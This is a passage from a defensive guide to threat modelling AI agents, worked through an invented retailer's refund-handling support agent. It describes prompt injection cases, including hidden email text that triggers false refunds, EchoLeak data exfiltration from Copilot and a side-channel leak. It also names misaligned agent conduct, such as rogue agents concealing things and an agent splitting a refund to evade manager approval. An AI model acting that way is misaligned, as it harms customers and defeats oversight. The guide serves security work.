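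The layers are harder to use. Huang puts tool misuse in layer 7. Leath and Huang describe the tools that an agent runs as layer 3 in one passage and layer 4 in another. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security firm Bishop Fox, puts an agent with too many privileges in layer 6 and later in layer 4. These inconsistencies don't matter much if the layers are only used to prompt ideas, but they will confuse a company that assigns each layer to a different team. Surprisingly, prompt injection isn't named in any of the seven lists and appears only in a later passage about conversational agents.

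*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies MAESTRO to a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. In the podcast episode *Decoding Mastro*, threat modelling practitioners Tarandach, Coles and Romeo discuss whether the framework is too complex for developers.

### Lists of risks and catalogues of attacks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes lists of the most important security risks in software. One list, updated in August 2026, covers applications that use language models, and another, from December 2025, covers agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of the first list, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the second.

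| Rank | Language model applications (2026) | Agentic applications (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
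| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency means a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. Rogue agents conceal things or pursue their own aims, so the agentic list explicitly includes models that go wrong without an attacker. Human-agent trust exploitation covers polished explanations that persuade a person to approve something harmful, as a convincing case summary might persuade the retailer's manager.

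In its announcement, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says it tested its experts' judgement for the 2026 list against thousands of real incidents. The most striking difference between the two was over prompt injection, which would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if few attackers were trying.

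Misinformation, however, is among the most frequent risks in the incident data, so the retailer should take wrong answers at least as seriously as hostile emails. OWASP takes the assume-breach approach to injection, though not by that name. It advises assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and limiting what the model can do.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a catalogue of attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit, groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access to a model. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* later listed 16 tactics and 84 techniques. MITRE also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it, which helps a team separate laboratory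 attacks from those that criminals use. The label "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in research.

ATLAS is most useful for working out the steps of an attack. Sundar (2026) reports in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE used it to map incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts without continuous human oversight, and to identify techniques that attackers depend on. Blocking one of these techniques could stop several attacks. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends ATLAS as a shared vocabulary and says that without one, teams may overlook risks or treat security as a box-ticking exercise. Because ATLAS describes what adversaries do, it offers little help with mistakes that involve no attacker.

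#### The agencies' five categories

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on agents, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It groups risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from agents with too much access, and from attackers who impersonate agents or steal their credentials.
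- Design and configuration risks include untested components from other companies and permissions that the software checks only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in a harmful way, deceive people, or follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and data, where one error can spread.
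- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish which component caused an action.

One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invented support agent. An agent handles customer support tickets, and its operator adds a scheduling component from another company without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component and gets access to account functions because the agent relies on old permission decisions. From there, the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer could easily miss this path if it thought only about hostile emails.

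The agencies recommend threat modelling with OWASP's material and ATLAS, but don't provide a procedure for working through a diagram. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which probably rules out an agent that reads customers' orders and can refund $2,000 on its own.

### How they compare

The table's effort ratings for PHANTOM-B, MAESTRO, the OWASP list for language models and ATLAS come from Shostack, who is rating his own framework against its competitors. The other effort ratings are rough judgements based on how much material there is to work through.

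| Framework | Intended user | Scope | Do accidents count? | Includes defences? | Effort | Is a compromised model an explicit case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Developers and security engineers | Any software system | In principle, but few questions lead to them | No | Low to learn, grows with the diagram | No |
| STRIDE-AI | Auditors | An AI system, from scope to report | Rarely | Partly, as a step in the process | Medium | Yes, through poisoning and alignment bypass |
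| PHANTOM-B | Teams that use a model | The parts that involve the model | Yes | No | Low | Partly, through injection and poisoning |
| MAESTRO | Security engineers, researchers, developers | Agents and everything around them | Partly | Yes | High | Yes, including misaligned goals |
| OWASP, language models | Developers, architects, security teams | Applications that use a model | Yes | Yes | Low to learn, medium to use | Yes, through injection and poisoning |
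| OWASP, agents | Builders and defenders of agents | Agents | Yes | Yes | Medium | Yes, including rogue agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Security analysts and attack testers | Attacks on AI systems | No | Yes | High | Yes, as the result of an attack |
| Agencies' guidance | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | Agents, from design to operation | Yes | Yes | Medium | Yes, as an insider threat |

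### The refund path under STRIDE and PHANTOM-B

The support agent's refund path runs from the customer's email through the mail program, the prompt builder, the model and the tool runner to the payments service. A team using STRIDE might find these threats:

| Category | Threat on the refund path |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone steals the tool runner's credential and sends refund requests directly to the payments service |
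| Tampering | Hidden text in an email changes the model's tool call |
| Repudiation | A customer denies receiving a refund, and the log doesn't link the payment to her email |
| Information disclosure | The agent replies to a forged address with details of somebody's order |
| Denial of service | Thousands of long emails delay real claims and increase the computing bill |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer obtains a refund that only a manager should approve |

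PHANTOM-B leads to a different list:

| Prompt | Threat on the refund path |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in an email changes the model's tool call |
| Hallucination | The model pays a late claim because it invents a 90-day returns period |
| Anthropomorphization | The system prompt appeals to the model's honesty, and the team counts this as a fraud control |
| Non-explainability | A customer asks why the agent refused her claim, and nobody can give her the real reason |
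| Training issues | The model applies other shops' returns rules, which it learned from the web |
| Over-reliance | Staff stop checking a sample of refunds because the agent has been right for months |
| Missing security engineering | The team hasn't reviewed the rest of the path |
| Biases | The agent refuses more valid claims written in clumsy English than in fluent English |

Both lists include the hidden text, under different names. Only STRIDE leads the team to the stolen credential. The thief never sends anything to the model, so the attack is outside the part of the system that PHANTOM-B covers. The prompt about missing security engineering is a reminder to check the rest of the path, but it doesn't specify what to look for.

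The team finds the bias only with PHANTOM-B. STRIDE misses it because none of the six properties it covers has failed. Every customer is who she says she is, nobody has altered any data, the log is complete, and the agent has the authority to refuse each claim. The retailer is still treating customers unfairly and may be breaking the law, and it could discover the bias only by comparing refusals across many claims.

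Neither list covers the agent that splits the sofa refund in two to avoid involving a manager. An experienced team might notice it under elevation of privilege or over-reliance, but neither framework contains a question about a model that pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means. The agencies' behaviour category covers this, as do MAESTRO and the OWASP list for agents.

### Does AI need new frameworks?

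Huang argues that STRIDE is a reasonable starting point but doesn't cover data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning, and works poorly for agents that behave unpredictably or interact with each other. Leath and Huang write that trust boundaries in conventional software mostly stay where the designers put them, while in an agent they are "dynamic and defined by the LLM's behavior at runtime". A single message might lead the model to read a file, query a database and send the results to an outside address, crossing a different boundary at each step.

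Shostack thinks a narrow supplement is enough. He writes that a single-purpose tool can be better at its job than a general one, and that ordinary data flow diagrams can already represent models and the tools they use. Similarly, the agencies want organisations to manage AI security as a whole within their existing security frameworks.

A model can use only the connections that developers have given it, though Leath and Huang are right that nobody can predict which tools it will call. The diagram has an arrow from the model to the tool runner whether or not the support agent responds to a particular email with a refund. A designer who assumes breach supposes that the model will use that connection in the worst possible way, so she doesn't need to predict its choices.

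Leath and Huang's own scan supports this reply. Their tool, TITO, reads an agent's source code without running it. In about three seconds, TITO identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats, including a path from a user's message to a tool that can run any command on the machine. TITO could find that path in advance because the developers had already built it. TITO also classifies threats with both MAESTRO and a variant of STRIDE, so in practice even MAESTRO's supporters use MAESTRO as a supplement.

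Their argument is stronger for agents that can install new tools, write and run programs, or start other agents. Such an agent can create connections that weren't there when the team drew its diagram. MAESTRO's layers don't solve this problem, but working through them gives the team a reason to check where new components come from. Leath and Huang also recommend rescanning the code whenever a developer changes it and reporting only the new threats, which would help with any agent that keeps acquiring tools.

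Bishop Fox's example of a flight-booking agent suggests the same roles for the two frameworks. When the agent only looks up records in an internal database, the threats are almost the same as for ordinary software, and STRIDE is enough. Once the agent deals with outside airlines and approval systems, Bishop Fox recommends using MAESTRO as well. The most serious problem in the example is that the agent can change the approvals database, and Bishop Fox notes that an analyst using STRIDE would also find this, as tampering.

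All three have something to sell or promote. Shostack offers training in threat modelling, Huang created MAESTRO, and Bishop Fox is a security consultancy. Shostack has the better argument for the support agent, whose developers decide in advance which tools it can use.

### Evidence that a framework finds more flaws

There is very little evidence that any of these frameworks helps a team find more real flaws. The best experiments studied STRIDE and predate AI agents. They usually measure precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and sometimes recall, the share of all correct threats that participants found. Recall matters more for finding flaws, because a team can get perfect precision by reporting one obvious threat.

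*Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier study in which students did fairly well on both precision and recall but worked slowly. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that examined each element of a diagram with teams that examined each interaction between elements. It didn't count missed threats, so it couldn't measure recall. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the teams that examined interactions did better, but the differences in productivity and precision weren't statistically significant.

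*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study in the car industry, shows that a longer list of threats isn't necessarily better. A team using STRIDE recorded 27 threats, and a team using a variant called eSTRIDE recorded 13. The researchers found no incorrect threats on either list, but 15 of the STRIDE team's entries were too vague to assess, leaving 12 usable threats to the eSTRIDE team's 13. Only one team used each method, so the study can't establish which method is better.

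For the newer frameworks, the evidence is weaker still. The STRIDE-AI test measured two defences, and Leath and Huang tested their own tool on a representative agent but did not compare its findings with a human team's. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) has a more useful design. It takes a MAESTRO-derived catalogue of threats to a payments protocol for agents and tests how many of them an automated STRIDE tool also produces in five runs, with an AI model judging the matches. But this measures how far two lists overlap, and a threat on both lists may still not be a real flaw. The researchers also wanted to test STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE, but found no public materials for reproducing either analysis.

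In a convincing trial, several teams would use different frameworks to list threats to the same AI product. Testers would then count how many of each team's threats they could turn into working attacks or observed errors. None of these studies does that. OWASP's incident data shows which problems occur, but not whether teams that use its list avoid them.

The retailer can at least estimate how much its own team has missed. Two people list threats separately, and the team counts how many appear on both lists. If one person finds *a* threats, the other finds *b*, and *c* are the same, the estimated total is

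$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{c}$$

With 14 threats on one list, 10 on the other and 7 in common, the estimated total is 20. The two lists contain 17 different threats, so about 3 are probably missing. The true number is likely to be higher, because the formula assumes every threat is equally easy to find, but both people will tend to notice the obvious ones.

### What to use

With so little evidence, teams should choose a framework mainly by how much work it takes and which threats it covers. A small team, such as three developers who run the support agent alongside other work, should use STRIDE on the whole diagram and PHANTOM-B wherever the model reads or writes. It should add one question from the agencies' behaviour category: how could the model do what we asked in a way we would forbid? Then it should assume the model is already compromised and trace every path from it to money, customer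 data and customers.

The team should use the OWASP list for agents last, to check for gaps. People who start from a list of ten risks may stop looking once they have ten answers. MAESTRO is probably too much for a team this size. On one moderately complex agent, Leath and Huang's tool produced 204 recommendations for defences, and three developers could not realistically work through them all.

A large company with many agents should start with the same combination for each product. Once it has agreed on which MAESTRO layer each component belongs to, it can use the framework to divide the work among the people responsible for models, data, servers and monitoring. Its attack testers can use ATLAS to turn the most serious threats into sequences of steps to test. The company should repeat the analysis whenever an agent gets a new tool, data source or model. It should also make one person responsible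 for threats that cross layers, because each specialist may otherwise assume somebody else is looking for them.

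## Working out how much damage a compromised model could do

The team also needs to work out the model's blast radius, which is the most damage its compromise could cause, because a list of threats doesn't show how much the retailer could lose. The team can do this without predicting how the model will go wrong, because the blast radius depends on what the model is connected to.

### Crossing out the model

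The team replaces the word "model" with "attacker" on the data flow diagram, then lists everything an attacker in that position could read, change, send or spend. This exercise follows nccdavid's 2024 argument that designers should treat a language model as a potential threat actor and deny it anything they would deny an attacker. It also applies David C's advice to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow.

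A compromised model can't be relied on to follow its system prompt. The retailer may have told the support agent to refund only damaged goods, but an attacker in the model's place would ignore that. A limit therefore counts only if conventional software enforces it, and so far the invented support agent has one such limit, a maximum of $2,000 per refund.

| | What the attacker could do | What the team has to look up |
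|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the emails, help articles, notes, system prompt and order records | Whether the order tool's account can see one customer's orders or everyone's |
| Change | Write notes that later sessions will read | Whether the same account can also edit orders or delivery addresses |
| Send | Write anything to customers from the retailer's own address, including links and images | Whether the mail program will write to someone who isn't the customer |
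| Spend | Issue refunds of up to $2,000 each and run up the computing bill | Whether anything limits the number of refunds or the daily total |

The last row contains the worst problem. Each refund is limited to $2,000, but the number of refunds is not limited, so one false refund of that size for each of the day's 10,000 emails would cost $20 million. Someone on the team may have mistaken the $2,000 limit for the most the agent could lose. Nothing in the retailer's own design would stop these refunds, though its bank would probably intervene long before the loss reached $20 million.

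The damage also depends on how the attacker got in. A hostile email affects the session that reads it and any other session that reads a note based on it, while a backdoor could affect all 10,000 sessions a day. The team should go through the list once for a single session and again for all sessions together.

The list leaves out the harm a model can do by failing to act. nccdavid gives the example of a model that shuts down a factory when conditions threaten workers' lives. If it malfunctioned or turned malicious, it could leave the machines running and workers could die, or it could keep stopping them and reduce production. The support agent has a similar but smaller role if staff rely on it to pass on reports of dangerous products. The team should add a row for anything people expect the model to notice.

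### Combinations of access

A quick test for the risk of data theft is whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

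A single tool can supply all three. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes researchers' attack on a connection between a coding assistant and databases hosted by Supabase. A developer asks the assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains a stranger's instructions. The assistant's account can read private tables as well as tickets, and it can write a message in the ticket, where the stranger will see it. Supabase recommends a read-only setting, which stops the assistant from writing the message.

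Willison doesn't think a filter can substitute for removing one of the three, because in web security catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade". Suppliers that fix these flaws usually block the route by which data could leave. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI released in June 2026, similarly limits outbound network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that a hostile instruction could still get into the prompt and make an answer wrong.

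The support agent meets all three of Willison's conditions, because it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and sends replies. But as Willison (2025) points out in *Prompt injection*, the test covers only data theft. A customer could trick the agent into issuing a false refund without any private data leaving the company.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

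- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages a person's inbox. A spam email could tell it to forward private messages to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only emails from trusted senders, which removes untrusted input (A), or by running it in a test environment with no real data, which removes access to private data (B). The developer can also restrict external communication (C) by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta says it shouldn't work autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check.

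The support agent has all three. At 30 seconds per email, a reviewer would need about 83 hours to check one day's 10,000 emails, so the retailer can't have a person approve everything. People also approve things they shouldn't. In an Anthropic study included in Willison's 2026 collection, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their coding tool's permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it.

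Willison likes Meta's rule but objected to its original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's answer is consistent, but it means a team can't apply the rule until it has worked out which systems matter, and that requires something like the substitution exercise.

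A bigger gap in Meta's rule is that it doesn't protect against a tampered model. The rule permits an internal coding agent that reads only trusted sources and can change live systems. If that agent's model has a backdoor, the agent could do enormous damage while complying with the rule.

Saved notes can also defeat a rule that applies to one session at a time. When a manager asks the support agent to make goodwill payments based on its notes, the session contains no emails, so it appears to have only B and C unless the team remembers that strangers influenced the notes.

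Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in a reply. Both tests are useful for spotting a dangerous design in a few minutes, but an agent that passes them can still do a lot of damage if it is compromised.

### EchoLeak

Aim Security found EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that needed no click from the user, in January 2025. Aim reported the flaw privately, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both companies published details on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public sources.

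Copilot works with whatever the employee can open. This included Outlook email, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. A single attack could leak only what was in the model's prompt at the time, which Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* lists as the chat history, any documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. An attacker could try again when the employee was asking about something else, so a cautious estimate of the damage would count everything the employee could open.

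The "send" row of the list has to include whatever happens to the model's text after the model writes it. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so a team that looked only at Copilot's tools might have left that row empty. The data could still leave through the answer itself, as in the attack on Bard.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing certain links and embedded images from external content before Copilot reads it. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Aim Labs adds that organisations can label sensitive documents or tell Copilot to ignore external emails. Removing links and images closes a route for sending data out. The other measures limit what an attacker can influence or steal, but make the assistant less useful.

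In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it doesn't rely on blocking every injection and designs its systems so that a successful one won't affect customers' security. That aim is right but hard to achieve. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, which Microsoft had fixed by the time it became public in June 2026. SearchLeak required a click, unlike EchoLeak, and used different weaknesses, but it also gave the attacker access to whatever the signed-in user could reach. Fixing EchoLeak had blocked one attack without reducing how much data another could expose.

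SearchLeak also put one-time login codes and password-reset links within reach, since people receive them by email. With one of those, an attacker could get into accounts unrelated to Copilot. The retailer should check for the same problem. If its courier sends password resets to the mailbox that the support agent reads, the courier account is part of the agent's blast radius.

### The support agent's losses

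For money, the team can put a figure on the damage. If attackers make *n* attempts a day, a share *p* of them succeed, and each success costs *c*, the expected loss in a year is

$$L = 365 \times n \times p \times c$$

If one email in a thousand is an attack, the retailer faces ten attempts a day. If 2% of them succeed, it suffers 0.2 successful attacks a day, or about 73 a year. If each one takes the full $2,000, the expected loss is $146,000 a year.

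| Design | Successes a year | Cost of each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 ceiling, 2% success rate | 73 | $2,000 | $146,000 |
| $2,000 ceiling, success rate halved to 1% | 36.5 | $2,000 | $73,000 |
| $50 ceiling, 2% success rate | 73 | $50 | $3,650 |

To cut the loss to $3,650 by improving the model alone, the retailer would need to lower the attack success rate to 0.05%, one fortieth of the original, and rely on that rate holding against new attacks. The $50 ceiling would make the customer with the cracked $340 coffee machine wait for an employee. It would save $142,350 a year, so on these figures it is worthwhile if the extra staff time and lost goodwill cost less than that.

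The calculation assumes that attackers behave the same way whatever the ceiling is. In reality, some might lose interest in $50, while others might claim it forty times. The number of attempts could also jump once an attack had worked. The retailer therefore needs a second figure that doesn't depend on the number of attempts or how often they work:

$$L_{\max} = D \times T$$

*D* is the most that the agent can pay out in any 24 hours, and *T* is the number of days until somebody stops the attack. Suppose honest refunds normally total about $12,000 a day, so the retailer sets a cap of $15,000. If an attack begins on a Friday evening and nobody stops it until Monday evening, the retailer loses at most $45,000, even if every email is an attack and every attack works.

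The bound holds only if software outside the model enforces the cap and the cap covers everything the agent can give away. An agent that has reached its refund limit might still send replacement sofas or issue credit notes. Once an attacker had used up the day's money, honest customers would also go without refunds, and the formula doesn't include that harm.

*T* is the less certain of the two numbers. An attack that uses the whole cap should be obvious by the next morning, but a thief who takes $300 a day could go unnoticed among ordinary refunds for a year and steal $109,500, more than twice the loss from the bad weekend. The team should estimate *T* separately for fast and slow attacks, then replace its guesses with measured times once it has practised detecting both.

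The same formula works for data if *D* is the number of customer records the agent can open in a day. At 10,000 lookups a day, an attacker could have 30,000 customers' records by Monday evening. The retailer can absorb the loss from a false refund, or sometimes recover the money, but it can't undo the copying of customer records.

### Ranking by impact or by expected loss

Risk managers usually rank threats by expected loss, which is impact multiplied by likelihood. In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft argues that this doesn't work for AI systems used on a massive scale, because something that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a global product. Microsoft adds that multiplying a severe impact by a small likelihood creates "false comfort" and pressures teams to dismiss the threat. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood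 to choose the response. People can handle rare, severe failures case by case, while frequent ones need automated controls.

The point about scale is an objection to using the likelihood of failure per email instead of per year. The support agent handles 3.65 million emails a year, so a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per email should happen three or four times a year. A team that multiplies the damage by that yearly figure has already accounted for scale.

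The stronger warning is that an expected-loss estimate can give false comfort. Suppose a leak of every customer's order history would cost the retailer $5 million, and someone guesses that it will happen once in a hundred years. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, which looks modest. A guess of once in ten years would make it $500,000 a year, and nobody at the retailer has evidence to choose between the two. The average also doesn't show that the retailer would lose the whole $5 million at once, which might close the business.

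Ranking by impact alone causes the opposite mistake. If the model makes ten plain errors a day and overpays by $50 each time, this threat would rank last because each error is trivial. But together the errors cost $182,500 a year, more than the $146,000 from attacks. The retailer also can't use impact alone to decide whether the $50 ceiling is worth the extra staff time.

The retailer should multiply likelihood by impact when it has counted how often an incident happens and could recover from another one. It should rank by impact alone when the harm can't be undone, when one occurrence could ruin the company, or when the likelihood is a guess. The likelihood of injection is often a guess, because it depends on attackers who may not have targeted the retailer yet.

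### Harm without a tool call

Microsoft's 2025 article counts an injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an unintended action. That rule is sensible for deciding which bug reports to fix, but it is too narrow for estimating damage because a model can do serious harm just by writing text.

The mildest harm is embarrassment. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD turned off its customer service bot after customers found that it would swear on request, according to an article in The Economist that Willison quotes. False safety advice is worse. A limit on refunds wouldn't prevent it, but the retailer can still estimate the scale. If 20 customers a day ask about faulty electrical goods and a compromised model goes unnoticed for three days, up to 60 people could get dangerous advice.

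Some companies already try to bias what assistants tell people. Microsoft found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies hidden behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. The prompts instruct the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If this works, the user may, weeks later, get slanted advice about health, money or security and have no reason to suspect it.

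A reply can also be used to attack someone else. Microsoft's 2025 article describes how an attacker could trick an assistant into sending phishing links, which lead to fake pages that steal passwords. The messages pass the usual checks against forged senders because they come from a real account. A customer has even more reason to trust a link in an email from the retailer's support address.

A model can leak information without stating it in a reply. nccdavid describes a program that shows users only whether a model found their joke funny. An attacker can ask the model to answer "funny" if its secret instructions begin with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and then work out the text by asking more questions like this. The support agent's decision to approve or refuse a claim could reveal information in the same way, so removing names and addresses from its replies wouldn't stop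 every leak.

Other software may also use the model's output without checking it. nccdavid's simplest example is a program that writes comma-separated spreadsheet files. One extra comma from the model could move a refund amount into the wrong column. A more dangerous case for the retailer would be a program that counts the emails the agent labels "safety" and alerts the product team when there are too many. If a compromised model labelled reports of burning kettles "late delivery", the team would get no alert and the kettles would stay on sale.

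### A sample risk register

The team should record its estimates in a register so that someone can check them later. This example register describes the support agent before the retailer adds any new limits, and all its figures are invented.

| Threat | Worst case | Frequency | Priority | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals other customers' orders | Every customer's name, address and purchases, permanently | Unknown | Highest, because nobody can undo it | Restrict the order tool to the sender's own orders |
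| The agent says a dangerous product is safe | Injury or death | Unknown until staff check a sample of replies | Highest, for the same reason | Send every report of an electrical fault to staff |
| A new version of the model has a backdoor | Money, data and replies in all sessions at once | Rare, with no basis for a number | High | Prepare to switch the agent off and return to an earlier model |
| An email gets the agent to pay a false refund | $20 million a day at one refund per email | About 73 a year, costing $146,000 | High | Lower the ceiling and add a daily cap |
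| The agent overpays by mistake | $50 each time | About ten a day, costing $182,500 a year | Medium | Check amounts automatically against the order |

Each threat also needs a named owner and a next review date. The team should mark which numbers are counts and which are guesses, since it can easily forget the difference after six months. When the retailer adds a limit, the owner should recalculate the worst case and record what is left as the residual risk.

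### Actions the system must never take

The team began ruling out actions when it drew up the inventory, and it can now complete the list. Each rule should apply to the whole system, so that it still holds when the model is the attacker. It should also be specific enough for conventional software to check. "Never issue an unfair refund" fails that test, because the software would have to judge what is fair. The retailer's list might look like this:

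- Never refund more on an order, in total, than the customer paid for it.
- Never pay a refund to any card except the one used for the purchase.
- Never exceed the daily cap, counting refunds, credit notes and replacement goods together.
- Never include one customer's data in a reply to another.
- Never send an email to an address that doesn't belong to the customer whose case it concerns.
- Never put a link or image from an outside website in a reply or on a staff screen.
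- Never let the agent change its own limits, permissions or logs.
- Never treat a saved note as proof that somebody approved a payment.
- Never tell a customer that a product reported as sparking, smoking or overheating is safe to use.

Software can check most of these with the order records and a few fixed rules. It can't reliably check the last one, because a model can reassure a customer in endless ways. Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm, rather than accept the risk by default. For the retailer, that means sending those emails to a person before the model can answer them.

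## Limiting what a compromised model can do

To enforce its list of forbidden actions, the retailer needs defences that would still work if an attacker chose every word the model wrote.

| Measure | Effect when an attacker chooses the model's output |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | None, because the attacker ignores them |
| Training the model to resist injection | None, because the training has already failed |
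| A filter on incoming text | None on text that got past it, or on a backdoor |
| A second model that reviews tool calls | Some, but the attacker can word a call to fool that model too |
| Approval by a person | Some, depending on what the person sees and how carefully they look |
| Removing a tool, or narrowing the account behind it | Full, because the attacker can't use access that isn't there |
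| A check on each tool call by conventional software | Full, for the rules the software contains |

Prompts, training and filters still make successful attacks rarer, so the retailer should use them, but they don't reduce the worst case. A filter, for example, forces the attacker to fool two models instead of one. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, expect better models and attack detection to remain heuristic defences, which often work but guarantee nothing.

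*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reaches a similar view of hidden instructions that lie dormant until triggered. Scanning a model's files misses an instruction that arrives later in a saved note, but a tampered model on a computer with no network connection can't send data anywhere by itself.

### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

Toolkits for building agents let a developer choose which tools the model can call, a control Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. This determines whether the support agent has a refund tool, while per-call authorization determines whether the agent may refund $340 on this order to this card.

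Many toolkits also check the format of a call, and developers can easily mistake this for authorization. A format check can reject a call with no order number or a refund amount that isn't a number, but it can't reject an attacker's account number, because that has the same format as anyone else's.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits to see whether they check the values in a call before running it. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general toolkits for building agents. The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to Stripe, a payments company.

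| Toolkit | What it checks by default | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool's name and usually the format of the arguments | Runs the tool. Developers can attach code that observes calls, but it isn't a dependable veto |
| LlamaIndex | Whether a tool of that name exists | Runs the tool with the model's arguments. If there is no such tool, it tells the model and raises no security alert |
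| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A fixed list of permitted actions, plus the limits on the operator's Stripe key | Passes on the amount, customer and payment that the model supplied |

By default, none of the three toolkits refuses a call because of the values in it. Mellafe Zuvic presents this as a design choice that leaves the check to the developer, not as a vulnerability. Developers can add their own check or require a person's approval. He looked at specific versions of the public code and couldn't see what checks Stripe's own servers might add. The toolkits may also have changed since June 2026, so the retailer should test its own version by sending it a call with bad values.

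### The five stages of ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, sits between the model and its tools. No model takes part in its decisions. It puts each call through five stages:

1. Scope: is the tool on the operator's list? If not, the call fails, so a misspelt or newly discovered tool name is no use to an attacker.
2. Authorization: is each restricted value, such as an account number or a web address, on the list of allowed values?
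3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, is the amount an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling?
4. Idempotency: has the surrounding software supplied a key that identifies this request? Such a key lets a payments service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every other stage, and refuses it if anything causes an error.

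The wording of the third stage comes from a bug. An early version refused a call if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Any comparison with the special value NaN ("not a number") is false, so a call with NaN as the amount went through. ScopeGate now allows a call only after checking that the amount is in range.

Suppose the retailer's refund function takes an order number, an amount and a card, and the ceiling is still $2,000. The customer with the cracked coffee machine is due $340. An attacker who bought a $15 mug sends an email with hidden text that makes the model request a $2,000 refund on his order, to a card he has never used at the shop.

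| Stage | Honest refund of $340 | Malicious refund of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Passes, because the refund tool is on the list | Passes for the same reason |
| Authorization | Passes, because the order is hers and she paid with this card | Fails, because the card isn't on the allowed list |
| Money ceiling | Passes, because $340 is below $2,000 | Not reached |
| Idempotency | Passes, because the software supplied a key | Not reached |
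| Default deny | Allowed | Refused |

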